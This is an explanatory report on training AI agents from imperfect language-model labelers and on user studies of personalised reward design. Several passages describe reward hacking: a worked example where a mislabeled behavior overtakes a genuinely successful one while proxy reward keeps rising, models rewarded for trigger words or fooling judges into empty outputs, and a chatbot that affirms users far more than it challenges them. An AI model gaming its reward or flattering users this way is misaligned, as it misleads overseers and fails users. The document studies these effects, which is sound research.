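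All the judges were good at noticing when an agent repeated actions unnecessarily, which is close to what the stubborn rule requires, but they were poor at noticing unintended side effects. GPT-3's 0.97 on "stubborn" may therefore be partly due to the choice of style, since a labeler needs little judgment to find repetition in the record.

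## How labeling errors affect what the agent learns

A labeler that is wrong about one episode in ten may only slow the agent's learning a little, or it may teach the agent the wrong behavior. Which of these happens depends mostly on whether the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of behavior.

### Equal error rates

Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate, and suppose for now that both are the same for every behavior. If a policy succeeds in a share p of its episodes, the labeler outputs "yes" for 1 − b of the successes and for a of the failures. The average proxy reward is therefore

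(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

When the model mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.58, and one that succeeds 70% of the time earns 0.66. The better policy still earns more, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. If a is the fraction of failures mislabeled as successes and b is the fraction of successes mislabeled as failures, average reward ranks policies correctly as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, every policy earns the same, and above 1 the order reverses.

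Statisticians call the factor 1 − a − b Youden's index. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a labeler that guesses at random has a factor of 0. The supervised baseline's factor in the versatile case was at most about 0.13.

A smaller gap takes more episodes to detect. Suppose one wants to tell two policies apart by their average labels over n episodes each. The chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of n, so if the gap is only 0.8 times as large, √n has to be 1/0.8 times as large. The number of episodes then grows by

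1 / (1 − a − b)²

| Errors each way | 1 − a − b | Episodes needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

This rough figure works best for policies that succeed about half the time. When an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes, perfect labels hardly vary, so errors add most of the variation. If 10% of successes are labeled as failures and 10% of failures as successes, the agent then requires about four times as many episodes as it would with perfect labels, instead of 1.6 times.

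Recent theory on this question mostly concerns language models trained on mathematics or programming problems, where an automatic checker scores each answer 1 or 0. These tasks differ from negotiation, but the reward has the same form. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that errors of this kind change how fast the model learns but not the final result, provided the factor is positive. They estimate that a factor of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. The formula above gives four times as many episodes, but the two results are compatible because the paper's calculation leaves out chance variation between episodes.

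### The correction for known error rates

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (label − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the language model labels 10% of failures "yes" (a = 0.1) and 20% of successes "no" (b = 0.2). The reward corrected for these errors is 0.9/0.7 = 9/7 for a "yes" and −0.1/0.7 = −1/7 for a "no". The average reward is then 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1 for a true success and 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0 for a true failure.

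*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) introduced this correction to reinforcement learning, adapting a 2013 method for training classifiers on noisy labels. The paper includes a proof that Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, still converges to the best policy with the corrected rewards. The number of samples it needs grows by at most a factor on the order of 1 / (1 − a − b)². On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of a standard learning algorithm by 84.6% at an error rate of 10%, and by 80.8% at 30%.

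The correction widens the gap between good and bad policies, but it increases the chance variation by the same factor, so the labels become no more informative. In Alice's training, REINFORCE subtracts a running average from each reward, so subtracting a would change nothing and dividing by 1 − a − b would act like a higher learning rate.

Many systems penalize a policy for moving too far from where it started, so the size of the reward relative to that penalty matters. Labeling errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, which makes the agent stop improving too early. Dividing the reward by 1 − a − b restores its size relative to the penalty.

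*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO, a common training method, cancels the correction entirely. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the rewards' spread. This removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so the paper applies the correction after the point where this step would normally take place and skips the division by the spread.

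Another proposed version needs only the false negative rate, b. It weights a "yes" by b and a "no" by b − 1. The average weight is (1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0 for a true success and −(1 − a − b) for a true failure, where a is the false positive rate, so the model learns by moving away from failures.

Someone has to estimate the error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes estimating them from a small calibration set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A user could similarly judge 50 successful and 50 failed episodes, but the estimate would be rough. If both error rates are 30%, the estimated divisor of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be off by a quarter. The paper reports modest gains on a set of programming problems, with one model's accuracy rising from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

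### Experiments with noisy checkers

Training often works even when experimenters flip a surprising number of labels at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers. In one, a model that started at 4.8% on a mathematics test reached 72.0% after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although the simple theory predicts that it would just learn more slowly.

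The effect of labeling errors also depends on how they are spread across answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a programming model lost less than one percentage point at tested error rates of up to 20%, and about two points at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the true losses may be larger. In these tests, each error affected all the sampled answers to a question. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the labels on 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

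Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python problems. As they had predicted, accuracy rose during training when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. The type of error also made some difference. Gupta and Joshi report that when 1 − a − b was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 after training without labeling errors. Training had a fixed length, so slower learning meant a lower final score.

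Real checkers don't flip labels at random. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a language model as judge, which is closer to Kwon and colleagues' labeler. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rules with rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
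| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

Training with the judge gave worse results than training with the rules for all four models. The Llama model ended up worse than before training, which shows that training on a language model's verdicts can do harm. Mathematics has exact answers, which favors a rule, so the comparison provides little evidence about objectives like "polite".

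In another test, the researchers made the checker's error rates depend on the answer's format. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in all of them. The factor 1 − a − b was always positive, at 0.75 or 0.35, yet uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with the two versions of the correction raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. Since the correction gives every "yes" the same value and every "no" the same value, this improvement must come from how strongly each label changed the model rather than from more accurate labels.

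### Unequal error rates: a worked example

If a labeler at temperature 0 mislabels a particular kind of episode, the errors don't average out, and an agent that produces more of those episodes gets more of the mistaken reward.

Suppose an agent's episodes at the start of training fall into three groups:

| Behavior | Share of episodes | Satisfies the user | Labeled "yes" | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
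| A | 20% | Always | 85% | 85% |
| B | 2% | Never | 95% | 5% |
| Everything else | 78% | Never | 5% | 95% |

Labeling accuracy is 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.78 × 0.95 = 0.912, or 91%. The labeler also looks good on balanced accuracy, at 89%. Its overall false positive rate is about 7% and its false negative rate is 15%. If these rates applied to every behavior, the agent would learn A, though it would need about 1.7 times as many episodes as with perfect labels.

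An agent that always does A earns a proxy reward of 0.85 per episode, while one that always does B earns 0.95, so the behavior with the highest proxy reward never satisfies the user.

In a simple model of training, a behavior becomes more common when its average label is above the agent's overall average, and less common when it is below. Under the replicator equation, which Rad and colleagues also use, a behavior's share after time t is proportional to its starting share times e^(rt), where r is its average label and t is in arbitrary units.

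| Time | A | B | Everything else | Average proxy reward | Labeling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.23 | 91% |
| 5 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.82 | 75% |
| 10 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0.87 | 68% |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 | 45% |
| 50 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0.94 | 10% |

The column for A is also the agent's true success rate, which rises quickly and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Someone who watched only the proxy reward would think training was going well throughout. Labeling accuracy falls from 91% to 10%, although the labeler hasn't changed, because the agent increasingly produces the episodes that the labeler gets wrong.

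An actual agent might never get that far. At the starting rates, B would appear about five times and A about 50 times in a run of 250 negotiations like Alice's, so the agent could settle on A before learning much about B. Stopping early could also help, but the right time to stop is unknown.

The correction for known error rates fails here. With the overall rates, it gives A an average reward of 1.00 and B (0.95 − 0.0725) / 0.7775, or about 1.13, which is more than a true success is worth. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some bias when errors depend on the behavior.

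The ranking is safe only if the labeler approves each good behavior more often than any bad one. If it approved B 80% of the time instead of 95%, A would win in the long run, although labeling accuracy would rise only from 91.2% to 91.5%. Approving A every time would also solve the problem, even with B still at 95%. A labeler that was right about 70% of every kind of episode would be much less accurate, but it would approve A 70% of the time and B only 30%, so the agent would learn slowly but end up doing what the user wants.

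### False positives the agent can learn to produce

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors of this kind. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. Training without these errors brought accuracy to 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

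A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic correctly, but a model rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues found that a word did the most damage if it was initially common and occurred mainly in wrong answers. Rare words that occurred mainly in wrong answers tended to disappear.

That finding does not show that B will die out, even though B is rare and always wrong. The checker in those tests accepted all correct answers, so a wrong answer could at best earn as much as a correct one. In the worked example, the labeler rejects A 15% of the time, which gives B a lasting advantage. The researchers tested false positives and false negatives separately and note that real checkers may combine several faults.

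Another experiment compared checkers that accepted answers close to the correct one. A checker that allowed errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, accepted fewer wrong answers before training than one that allowed both. But it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily in that direction. A lower error rate before training therefore did not guarantee a better agent.

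False negatives were less harmful. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every answer. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another got past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but with a delay. A negotiating agent could similarly avoid a kind of success that its labeler fails to recognize, even though the user might have preferred it.

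Language-model judges have been fooled, and models trained on their scores have collapsed into repetitive or empty outputs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, certain opening phrases could fool the judge, and after training 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Alice has less room for such tricks because she can choose from only five moves. But she could end every negotiation immediately, which is her nearest equivalent to an empty answer, and she would learn to do so if the labeler approved those records.

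Labeling errors don't always cause collapse, even when they never average out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming problems using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about 105 per problem. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, which inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, models trained with them did only 0.2 points worse than models trained with the larger set. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 400 training steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. There was no sign that the models learned to look for gaps in the tests, though larger models or longer training might give a different result.

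### Accuracy before and after training

Labeling accuracy partly predicts whether training improves the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a checker that was far more accurate than another on a fixed set of answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. An agent can also do better than the accuracy of its labels would predict, as happened in the matrix games.

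Labeling errors can also follow a simple pattern that the overall error rate doesn't show. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, found that harmless details such as a final period or a line break caused most of the errors. The pattern matters because it determines what a model has to do to earn or lose the reward.

Before training, Zhang sampled answers from the model and noted which problems had tests that accepted wrong programs. The results predicted well where false rewards would occur during training (a rank correlation of 0.80), but not how much damage they would do. Such a check can easily miss a rare behavior. In the worked example, a random sample of 50 episodes from the start of training has a 36% chance of containing no B.

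Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Kwon and colleagues partly do this by averaging labeling accuracy for the negotiations over the episodes that Alice produced during training. This average mixes early episodes with late ones, so it can look acceptable even if the labels have become unreliable by the end. The problem would show up in their separate figure for agent accuracy, but that figure depends on an exact rule.

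For an objective without such a rule, the user has to judge some of the trained agent's episodes herself before seeing the labels. Even 20 episodes are informative. If the agent had learned B, all 20 would be failures. If she approved all 20, she could be about 95% confident that the agent fails less than 14% of the time in the situations she sampled.

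## Studies in which users judge for themselves

When an objective has no exact rule, only the user can tell whether a label is right. Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten users rated agents trained on the users' own examples. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) compares the labels 30 people gave to episodes with a language model's labels.

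### A pilot with ten users

Each user in the pilot chose a negotiation style for Alice, either one of the four existing styles, whose rules the users didn't know, or one of their own. The user then read ten negotiations by an agent trained only to score points and picked three: one that showed the style, one that did not, and a third of either kind. The user labeled each "yes" or "no" and gave a short reason. These three examples went into the prompt, and Alice trained on GPT-3's labels as in the main experiment.

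For comparison, the researchers trained a second agent on the reverse of the user's verdicts. Both agents then played ten test negotiations, and the user rated how well each agent matched her style, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Agent | Average rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the user's examples | 3.72 | 1.20 |
| Trained on the reversed verdicts | 1.56 | 1.05 |

The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Four users chose a gentle style such as polite, considerate or push-over, two chose versatile, and four chose a tougher style such as stubborn or ambitious. The same procedure served all of them, and only the user's part of the prompt changed.

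A rating of 3.72 is above the middle of the scale but not close to the top. Given the spread of 1.2, a fair number of individual ratings were probably 3 or lower.

The second agent is an easy comparison because the researchers trained it to do the opposite of what the user wanted. Suppose GPT-3 labeled only 60% of successes and 60% of failures correctly, and reversing the verdicts reversed its labels. After enough training, one agent could still end up close to the user's wishes and the other far from them, even though the labels were only slightly better than guesses. So the gap in the ratings shows that the labels were better than chance, but it is weak evidence of how accurate they were.

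The pilot can't show how much a user's own examples added, because users didn't rate a neutral agent for comparison. The researchers could have used the agent that produced the example negotiations. If a user who wanted a competitive negotiator had given that agent a 3.5, her examples would have added almost nothing, whereas a 2 would have meant they added a lot.

The users never labeled the negotiations that GPT-3 labeled during training, so the pilot didn't measure GPT-3's labeling accuracy. One can't infer it from the users' ratings either, because an agent can do better or worse than the labels it was trained on. Kwon and colleagues described the pilot as a first step and planned a larger study.

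### Politeness in five moves

At least one user asked for a polite agent, but with only five moves, Alice probably couldn't be polite in the usual sense. The code "disagree" would stand for both "I'm sorry, but I really need the hat" and "No way".

The record can still show a few things that people associate with politeness, but each of them fits another style about as well.

| What the record can show | Why it might seem polite | What else it might be |
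|---|---|---|
| Alice proposes and never insists | She asks instead of demanding | Versatile |
| She accepts Bob's offer quickly | She doesn't haggle | Push-over |
| She asks for less after each refusal | She responds to what Bob wants | Compromising |
| She never ends the talks without a deal | She doesn't walk out on him | Push-over |

A person can be polite throughout a negotiation and concede nothing. Alice can't show this combination, so in her case it is hard to tell a polite agent from a generous one.

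The user chose the word "polite" before she saw any records. She then had to find a polite example among ten negotiations by an agent trained to score points, and such agents tended to repeat unfair proposals. She probably settled on something visible, such as a fair offer, and later rated the trained agents by the same standard. If so, her rating would be a valid test of that narrower idea. It would not show how polite Alice would seem in ordinary sentences, because those would have to come from a separate component that Alice's training does not affect.

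### A dialogue about the user's criteria

In the pilot, the user had to know what she meant by a style before she explained it. Blair, Larson and Law doubt that people usually know this in advance, drawing on psychology research suggesting that people often form a preference only when they encounter and think about concrete cases. In their method, a language model therefore discusses the objective with the user before any labeling starts. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes some of the steps in more detail.

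Their main example is a simulated orchard, a grid of 6 × 6 squares divided into four quarters. Each quarter belongs to one agent. The blue agent earns points for apples and nothing for garbage, and the user decides whether it treats its neighbors respectfully. The method has six steps:

1. A program collects more than 1,000 episodes and sorts them into groups of similar ones.
2. The user watches the most typical episode of each group and explains, in one to three sentences, whether the agent is respectful.
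3. A language model reads these episodes and explanations, guesses which criteria the user is applying, and suggests others.
4. The user replies to the guess and the suggestions. If she has changed her mind, she can go back and explain the first episodes again.
5. The labeler judges a second pool of episodes, and the user explains the one it is least sure about.
6. The labeler receives the whole conversation in its prompt and labels new episodes.

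The sorting in the first step uses a standard technique called k-means clustering. The program turns each episode τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), which records where the agents, apples and garbage are at each moment. It then forms k groups C₁ to Cₖ so as to minimize

Σᵢ Σ_{τ in Cᵢ} ‖φ(τ) − μᵢ‖²

where μᵢ is the average of group i. This makes the episodes within each group as alike as possible. The user sees the episode closest to each average. Without this step, all her examples might show the agent quietly picking apples at home. The groups depend on positions, however, and these may not be what matters to her. Two episodes can follow almost the same path and differ only in whether the agent takes a neighbor's apple on the way.

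In the third step, the model's reply might be that the user seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, followed by a question about whether she also minds it stealing apples or gives it credit for clearing up garbage. Her answer gives the labeler information about situations missing from her examples.

For the fifth step, the program compares the probabilities p₁ and p₀ that the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful":

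uncertainty = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

An episode with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.46 has an uncertainty of 0.94, and one with 0.90 and 0.08 has 0.18. The user explains the first, because her answer is more likely to change how the labeler treats similar cases. A possible weakness is that the labeling prompt in the 2024 preprint also tells the model to reason before it answers, which can make even a difficult case look certain.

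The full method repeats the discussion until the user's view is stable, and it repeats the fifth step until no episode exceeds a set level of uncertainty. To save time, the two studies allowed only one round of each. The final reward is 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀, and 0 otherwise.

### "Respectful" behavior in an orchard

The first study had 21 participants, all from the University of Waterloo. The dialogue took them 16 minutes on average. Afterwards everyone labeled the same 50 episodes, which took another 14 minutes. The researchers used 30 of each person's labels to train small classifiers and tested every method on the remaining 20. They also tested a prompt adapted from Kwon and colleagues' method, with explained examples but no dialogue.

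| Source of the labels | Judged episodes per person | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with dialogue | 4, with explanations | 68% |
| Language model without dialogue | 4, with explanations | 59% |
| Separate classifier for each person | 30 | 59% |
| One classifier for everyone | 30 | 48% |

The dialogue improved balanced accuracy by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 13. The figures for a single person are rough. If only five of a person's 20 test episodes were respectful, changing the label on one of those five would shift that person's balanced accuracy by 10 points.

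Reflection may not have produced the whole gain. According to the 2025 paper, the program chose examples for the comparison prompt by variety and uncertainty, as it did for the dialogue. But according to the 2024 preprint, that prompt contained only what the user wrote in the second step. If so, it lacked both the difficult episode from the fifth step and the discussion. Timing also matters because participants labeled the test episodes after the dialogue, and the explanations they gave before it may describe views they had since given up.

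The participants' ideas of respect differed a good deal. The researchers found 12 criteria in the conversations, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, took other agents' apples, or cleared up garbage before it ate. One participant used a single criterion and three used seven. Only two participants used the same set. On average, two participants shared 36% of the criteria that either used.

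Fleiss' kappa for the 50 episodes was 0.336, which is usually called fair agreement. (The preprint gives 0.23 in one passage and 0.336 elsewhere.) This figure also provides a useful yardstick for the labeler. If all participants call about the same share of episodes respectful, then one person's labels predict another's with a balanced accuracy of

(1 + κ) / 2 = (1 + 0.336) / 2, or about 67%

After a 16-minute conversation, the labeler matched a participant about as well as another participant picked at random would have. It may have learned something personal about each user, but it may also have relied largely on what most people mean by respect. One could test this by comparing each person's labeler with the other participants' labels, where its accuracy should drop if it had learned that person's own definition.

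The participants agreed with each other well above chance, so a good shared classifier should have scored above 50%. Its score of 48% is therefore weak evidence for Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the participants' definitions varied too much for one model. The classifier had 630 labels, 21 times as many as each personal one, but they covered at most 50 different episodes because everyone judged the same ones. With so little variety, a network can easily learn to predict the more common label every time, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

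### Driving dilemmas

The second study used the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car must either stay on course and hit four girls and a female doctor crossing on a red signal, or swerve and hit four boys and a male doctor crossing on green. Nine participants discussed their views with the system and then decided 50 dilemmas each. The researchers reported plain accuracy this time.

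| Source of the labels | Judged dilemmas per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with dialogue | 6, with explanations | 65% |
| Language model without dialogue | 6, with explanations | 53% |
| Separate classifier for each person, numbers as input | 30 | 79% |
| One classifier for everyone, numbers as input | 30 | 77% |
| Separate classifier for each person, images as input | 30 | 67% |
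| One classifier for everyone, images as input | 30 | 77% |

Including the dialogue in the prompt again helped, but the evidence is weak. The study had nine people, and the 12-point gain has a 95% interval of 4 to 27 points and a p-value of 0.05. The prompt without dialogue did little better than chance.

A small classifier trained on 30 plain decisions was 14 points more accurate than the language model with its dialogue. The 79% reported in the preprint contradicts one of its figure captions, which describes the dialogue method as consistently the best. The classifier benefited from its input, a list of 26 numbers that directly compared the two outcomes, for example in how many people or children each would kill. These numbers closely match the participants' reasons. Eight of the nine wanted to minimize casualties, and eight considered whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

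The text given to the language model contained much the same information, though, so missing facts are unlikely to explain its failure. More likely, it could not infer how to weigh them. Six explained dilemmas can show that a user cares about both the number of people saved and traffic rules, but they may not show how many people crossing on red she would sacrifice to save one crossing on green. A classifier trained on thirty decisions has a better chance of estimating this.

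The dialogue needed fewer examples but took 18 and a half minutes on average, whereas 30 labels would have taken about 7 minutes at the participants' pace. Labeling was both better and faster in this study. In the orchard, 30 labels would have taken about 8 minutes but given a less accurate labeler than the 16-minute dialogue.

The participants agreed with each other more than in the orchard, with a kappa of 0.460. With two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 50%, so two participants must have agreed on average in at least 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.50 = 73% of the dilemmas. Copying another participant's decisions would therefore have predicted a participant's decisions better than her personal labeler did.

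### Labels without a trained agent

Neither study trained an agent. Blair and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to trained agents, because Kwon and colleagues found that agent accuracy mirrored labeling accuracy. That finding held for the ultimatum game, but in the negotiations, agents trained on GPT-2's labels did far worse than the accuracy of those labels suggested.

If the orchard labeler made its errors evenly across all kinds of behavior, an agent could still learn from it, though slowly. The agent would need roughly eight times as many episodes as with perfect labels at a balanced accuracy of 68%, and about 31 times as many at 59%. By this estimate, the dialogue made a large practical difference.

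However, the errors are unlikely to be evenly spread. One of the 12 criteria was whether the agent entered a neighbor's orchard while the owner was away. If a labeler overlooks such entries and the agent also earns points for apples, the agent could learn to wait until a neighbor leaves and then take the apples. The user would discover this only by watching the trained agent.

### Why constructed rules were easier

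GPT-3's labeling accuracy was 0.90 in the negotiations with constructed rules. The figures for real users are far lower, but the two sets aren't strictly comparable because the 68% is a balanced accuracy and the tasks differ.

The prompts revealed much more about the criteria in the constructed tests than in the orchard study, because each style had one criterion and the explanations nearly stated it. A participant in the orchard study explained four episodes in her own words and might have had seven criteria in mind. One or more of the 12 criteria can be selected in 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 ways, without considering which matter most.

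Many participants also ranked their criteria or attached conditions to them. Some allowed an agent to enter a neighbor's orchard if the neighbor had entered the agent's orchard first. The labeler had no information about this exception unless the situation came up in one of the four episodes or in the discussion.

The labeler also worked from text, while participants watched videos. For each moment, it read a grid of letters, with M for the main agent, A for an apple, G for garbage and B for any of the other agents, along with notes on what the main agent did. Because all three neighbors were marked B, the labeler would have to trace each B from one grid to the next to work out whether an owner was away. The researchers chose text because models that could process images had done poorly on such grids in early tests.

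This can explain only part of the problem, because the labeler was right only 65% of the time on the driving dilemmas, which needed no grid and gave the relevant facts in a short paragraph.

The age of the models probably matters too. The 2025 paper states that the system used GPT-3.5. The preprint, which reports the same two studies, names GPT-4 Turbo as the model that guessed the user's criteria but doesn't name the labeler. Whichever model did the labeling was several generations older than those of 2026. A current model would presumably follow the letters on the grid and the exceptions in an explanation more reliably, but it would still have to guess at any exception the user never mentioned.

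### Definitions that changed during the session

Many of the orchard participants changed their definition of respect while they used the system, whereas a constructed rule stays the same throughout an experiment. In interviews, several described starting with a simple idea, such as staying in one's own orchard, and adding to it when an episode didn't fit. Five said that the model's suggestions had made them reconsider, though others kept their original view. A third of the participants went back to explain the first episodes again.

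Results from the driving study were more mixed. One participant noticed needing further criteria whenever the first ones led to a tie. Another applied the same rules throughout. A third decided three or four of the hardest dilemmas by what they called "vibes", which an explanation in a prompt cannot convey to a labeler.

Such changes make a labeler's task harder because its prompt contains the whole conversation, including explanations the user no longer agrees with. The 50 test labels may also be inconsistent. If a participant revised her definition halfway through, her early and late labels follow different rules, and no labeler with a fixed rule can match them all.

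It is also unclear how much the dialogue reveals what a user wants and how much it influences her. A suggestion about garbage may remind her of something she cares about, or it may give her a criterion she would never have used. In the second case, the labeler's accuracy can rise partly because the user has moved towards the model's idea of respect. Blair and colleagues consider the changes a refinement, which may well be true for some participants. They collected the test labels only after the dialogue, though, so they can't show how much each person's labels changed.

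*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a different chatbot, gives some reason for caution. The chatbot was designed to help people reflect, and in one study it was instructed not to validate everything automatically. After participants took a position, it affirmed them 42 times more often than it challenged them. In 45% of its attempts to bring a discussion to a decision, it endorsed one of the options while asking the participant to choose. Blair and colleagues' system offers alternatives instead of praise, so it may influence people less, or in another direction. One could measure this by having participants label some episodes both before and after the dialogue, and omitting the suggestions for half of the participants. Testing them again a week later would show whether they still held their revised definitions.

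Giving every participant the same objective makes their ratings easier to compare. In the user study of *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants read a specification of how an agent should behave in a simulated rescue or kitchen task, then watched videos of trained agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the specification. But the participants hadn't written the specification, so their ratings can't show whether a user's own words would have produced an agent that she wanted.

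### The ceiling set by inconsistency

People also make plain mistakes. They overlook a move, press the wrong key or judge a borderline case differently on another day. Suppose a user has a settled view of every episode but gives the wrong label at random with probability e. If she labels the same episode twice, the two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

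(1 − e)² + e²

With e = 0.10, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so she agrees with herself 82% of the time. A labeler that always matched her settled view would still disagree with her mistaken labels, so its labeling accuracy could be no higher than 1 − e, or 90%.

| User's random errors | Agreement with her own earlier labels | Highest possible labeling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
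| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |

The ceiling can be even lower for balanced accuracy when one label is rare. If a user really considers 20 of 100 episodes respectful but mislabels 10% of each kind, she labels 18 of those 20 "respectful", along with 8 of the other 80. A labeler that always judged correctly what she really thinks would then agree with 18 of her 26 "respectful" labels (69%) and 72 of her 74 "disrespectful" ones (97%), for a balanced accuracy of 83%. The orchard study had unequal numbers of the two labels, so its 68% may be closer to the ceiling than it appears.

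In the driving study, random errors can't explain most of the shortfall. If a labeler matches the user's settled view in a share q of episodes, its measured accuracy is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With e = 0.10, a measured accuracy of 65% corresponds to a q of about 69%, so the user's mistakes would lower the measured accuracy by only about 4 points. For a perfect labeler to score 65%, participants would have had to err 35% of the time. This is very unlikely, because the classifier predicted 79% of their decisions, so their error rate can't have been much above 21%.

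Neither paper reports that anyone labeled an episode twice, so the actual ceilings are unknown. Repeating 20 of the 50 episodes in a different order would have taken each participant about five more minutes. One person's result would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 points if she agreed with herself 82% of the time. But the average over 21 people would be precise enough to show how much of the gap between 68% and 100% a better labeler could close.

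## Language-model ratings of social agents compared with human raters

A single user can label only a limited number of episodes before she gets tired or contradicts herself, so researchers who study the social skills of language models often use outside raters, who judge each episode by a goal someone else wrote. If a model's ratings agree with theirs, the model applies a written standard much as people do, but this agreement can't show whether the standard is what a particular user wants.

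### Conversations with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated environment where two characters talk freely and each pursues a private goal. Language models usually play the characters, though people can too. In one scenario, the seller of a used BMW wants at least $3,400. In another, an antique chair is listed at $100, and the seller hopes to get $90 while the buyer hopes to pay $80. Both know the listed price, but neither knows the other's target.

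Each character also has an occupation, a personality and a secret. How much the other character knows about these depends on their relationship. Friends know everything except the secret, and strangers know nothing. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 90 scenarios inspired by earlier datasets, such as the DealOrNoDeal negotiations, and checked them by hand. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

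An episode lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, a character speaks, gestures, performs an action such as playing music, does nothing or leaves. Unlike Alice, who has five moves, these characters can apologize or threaten, so a labeler can judge their politeness from what they say.

After the episode, GPT-4 rates each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion is the closest to the labels in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. The prompt contains the character's goal and the conversation, and GPT-4 returns a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of a yes or no, along with a reason.

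### GPT-4 and the crowd raters

To check whether people would score similarly, the researchers had workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate 200 episodes. The workers received the same instructions as GPT-4 and didn't know whether a person or a model had played a character. Several workers rated each character, and the researchers averaged their ratings to get the human score. The last two columns of the table show how closely GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores.

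| Dimension | Range | What the score measures | Model playing | Person playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses, immediate and long-term | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behavior was natural and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
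| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Violations of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Secrets the character gave away | 0.22 | – |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. When models are playing, that share is about half for goal completion (0.71²) and only 5% for secrets.

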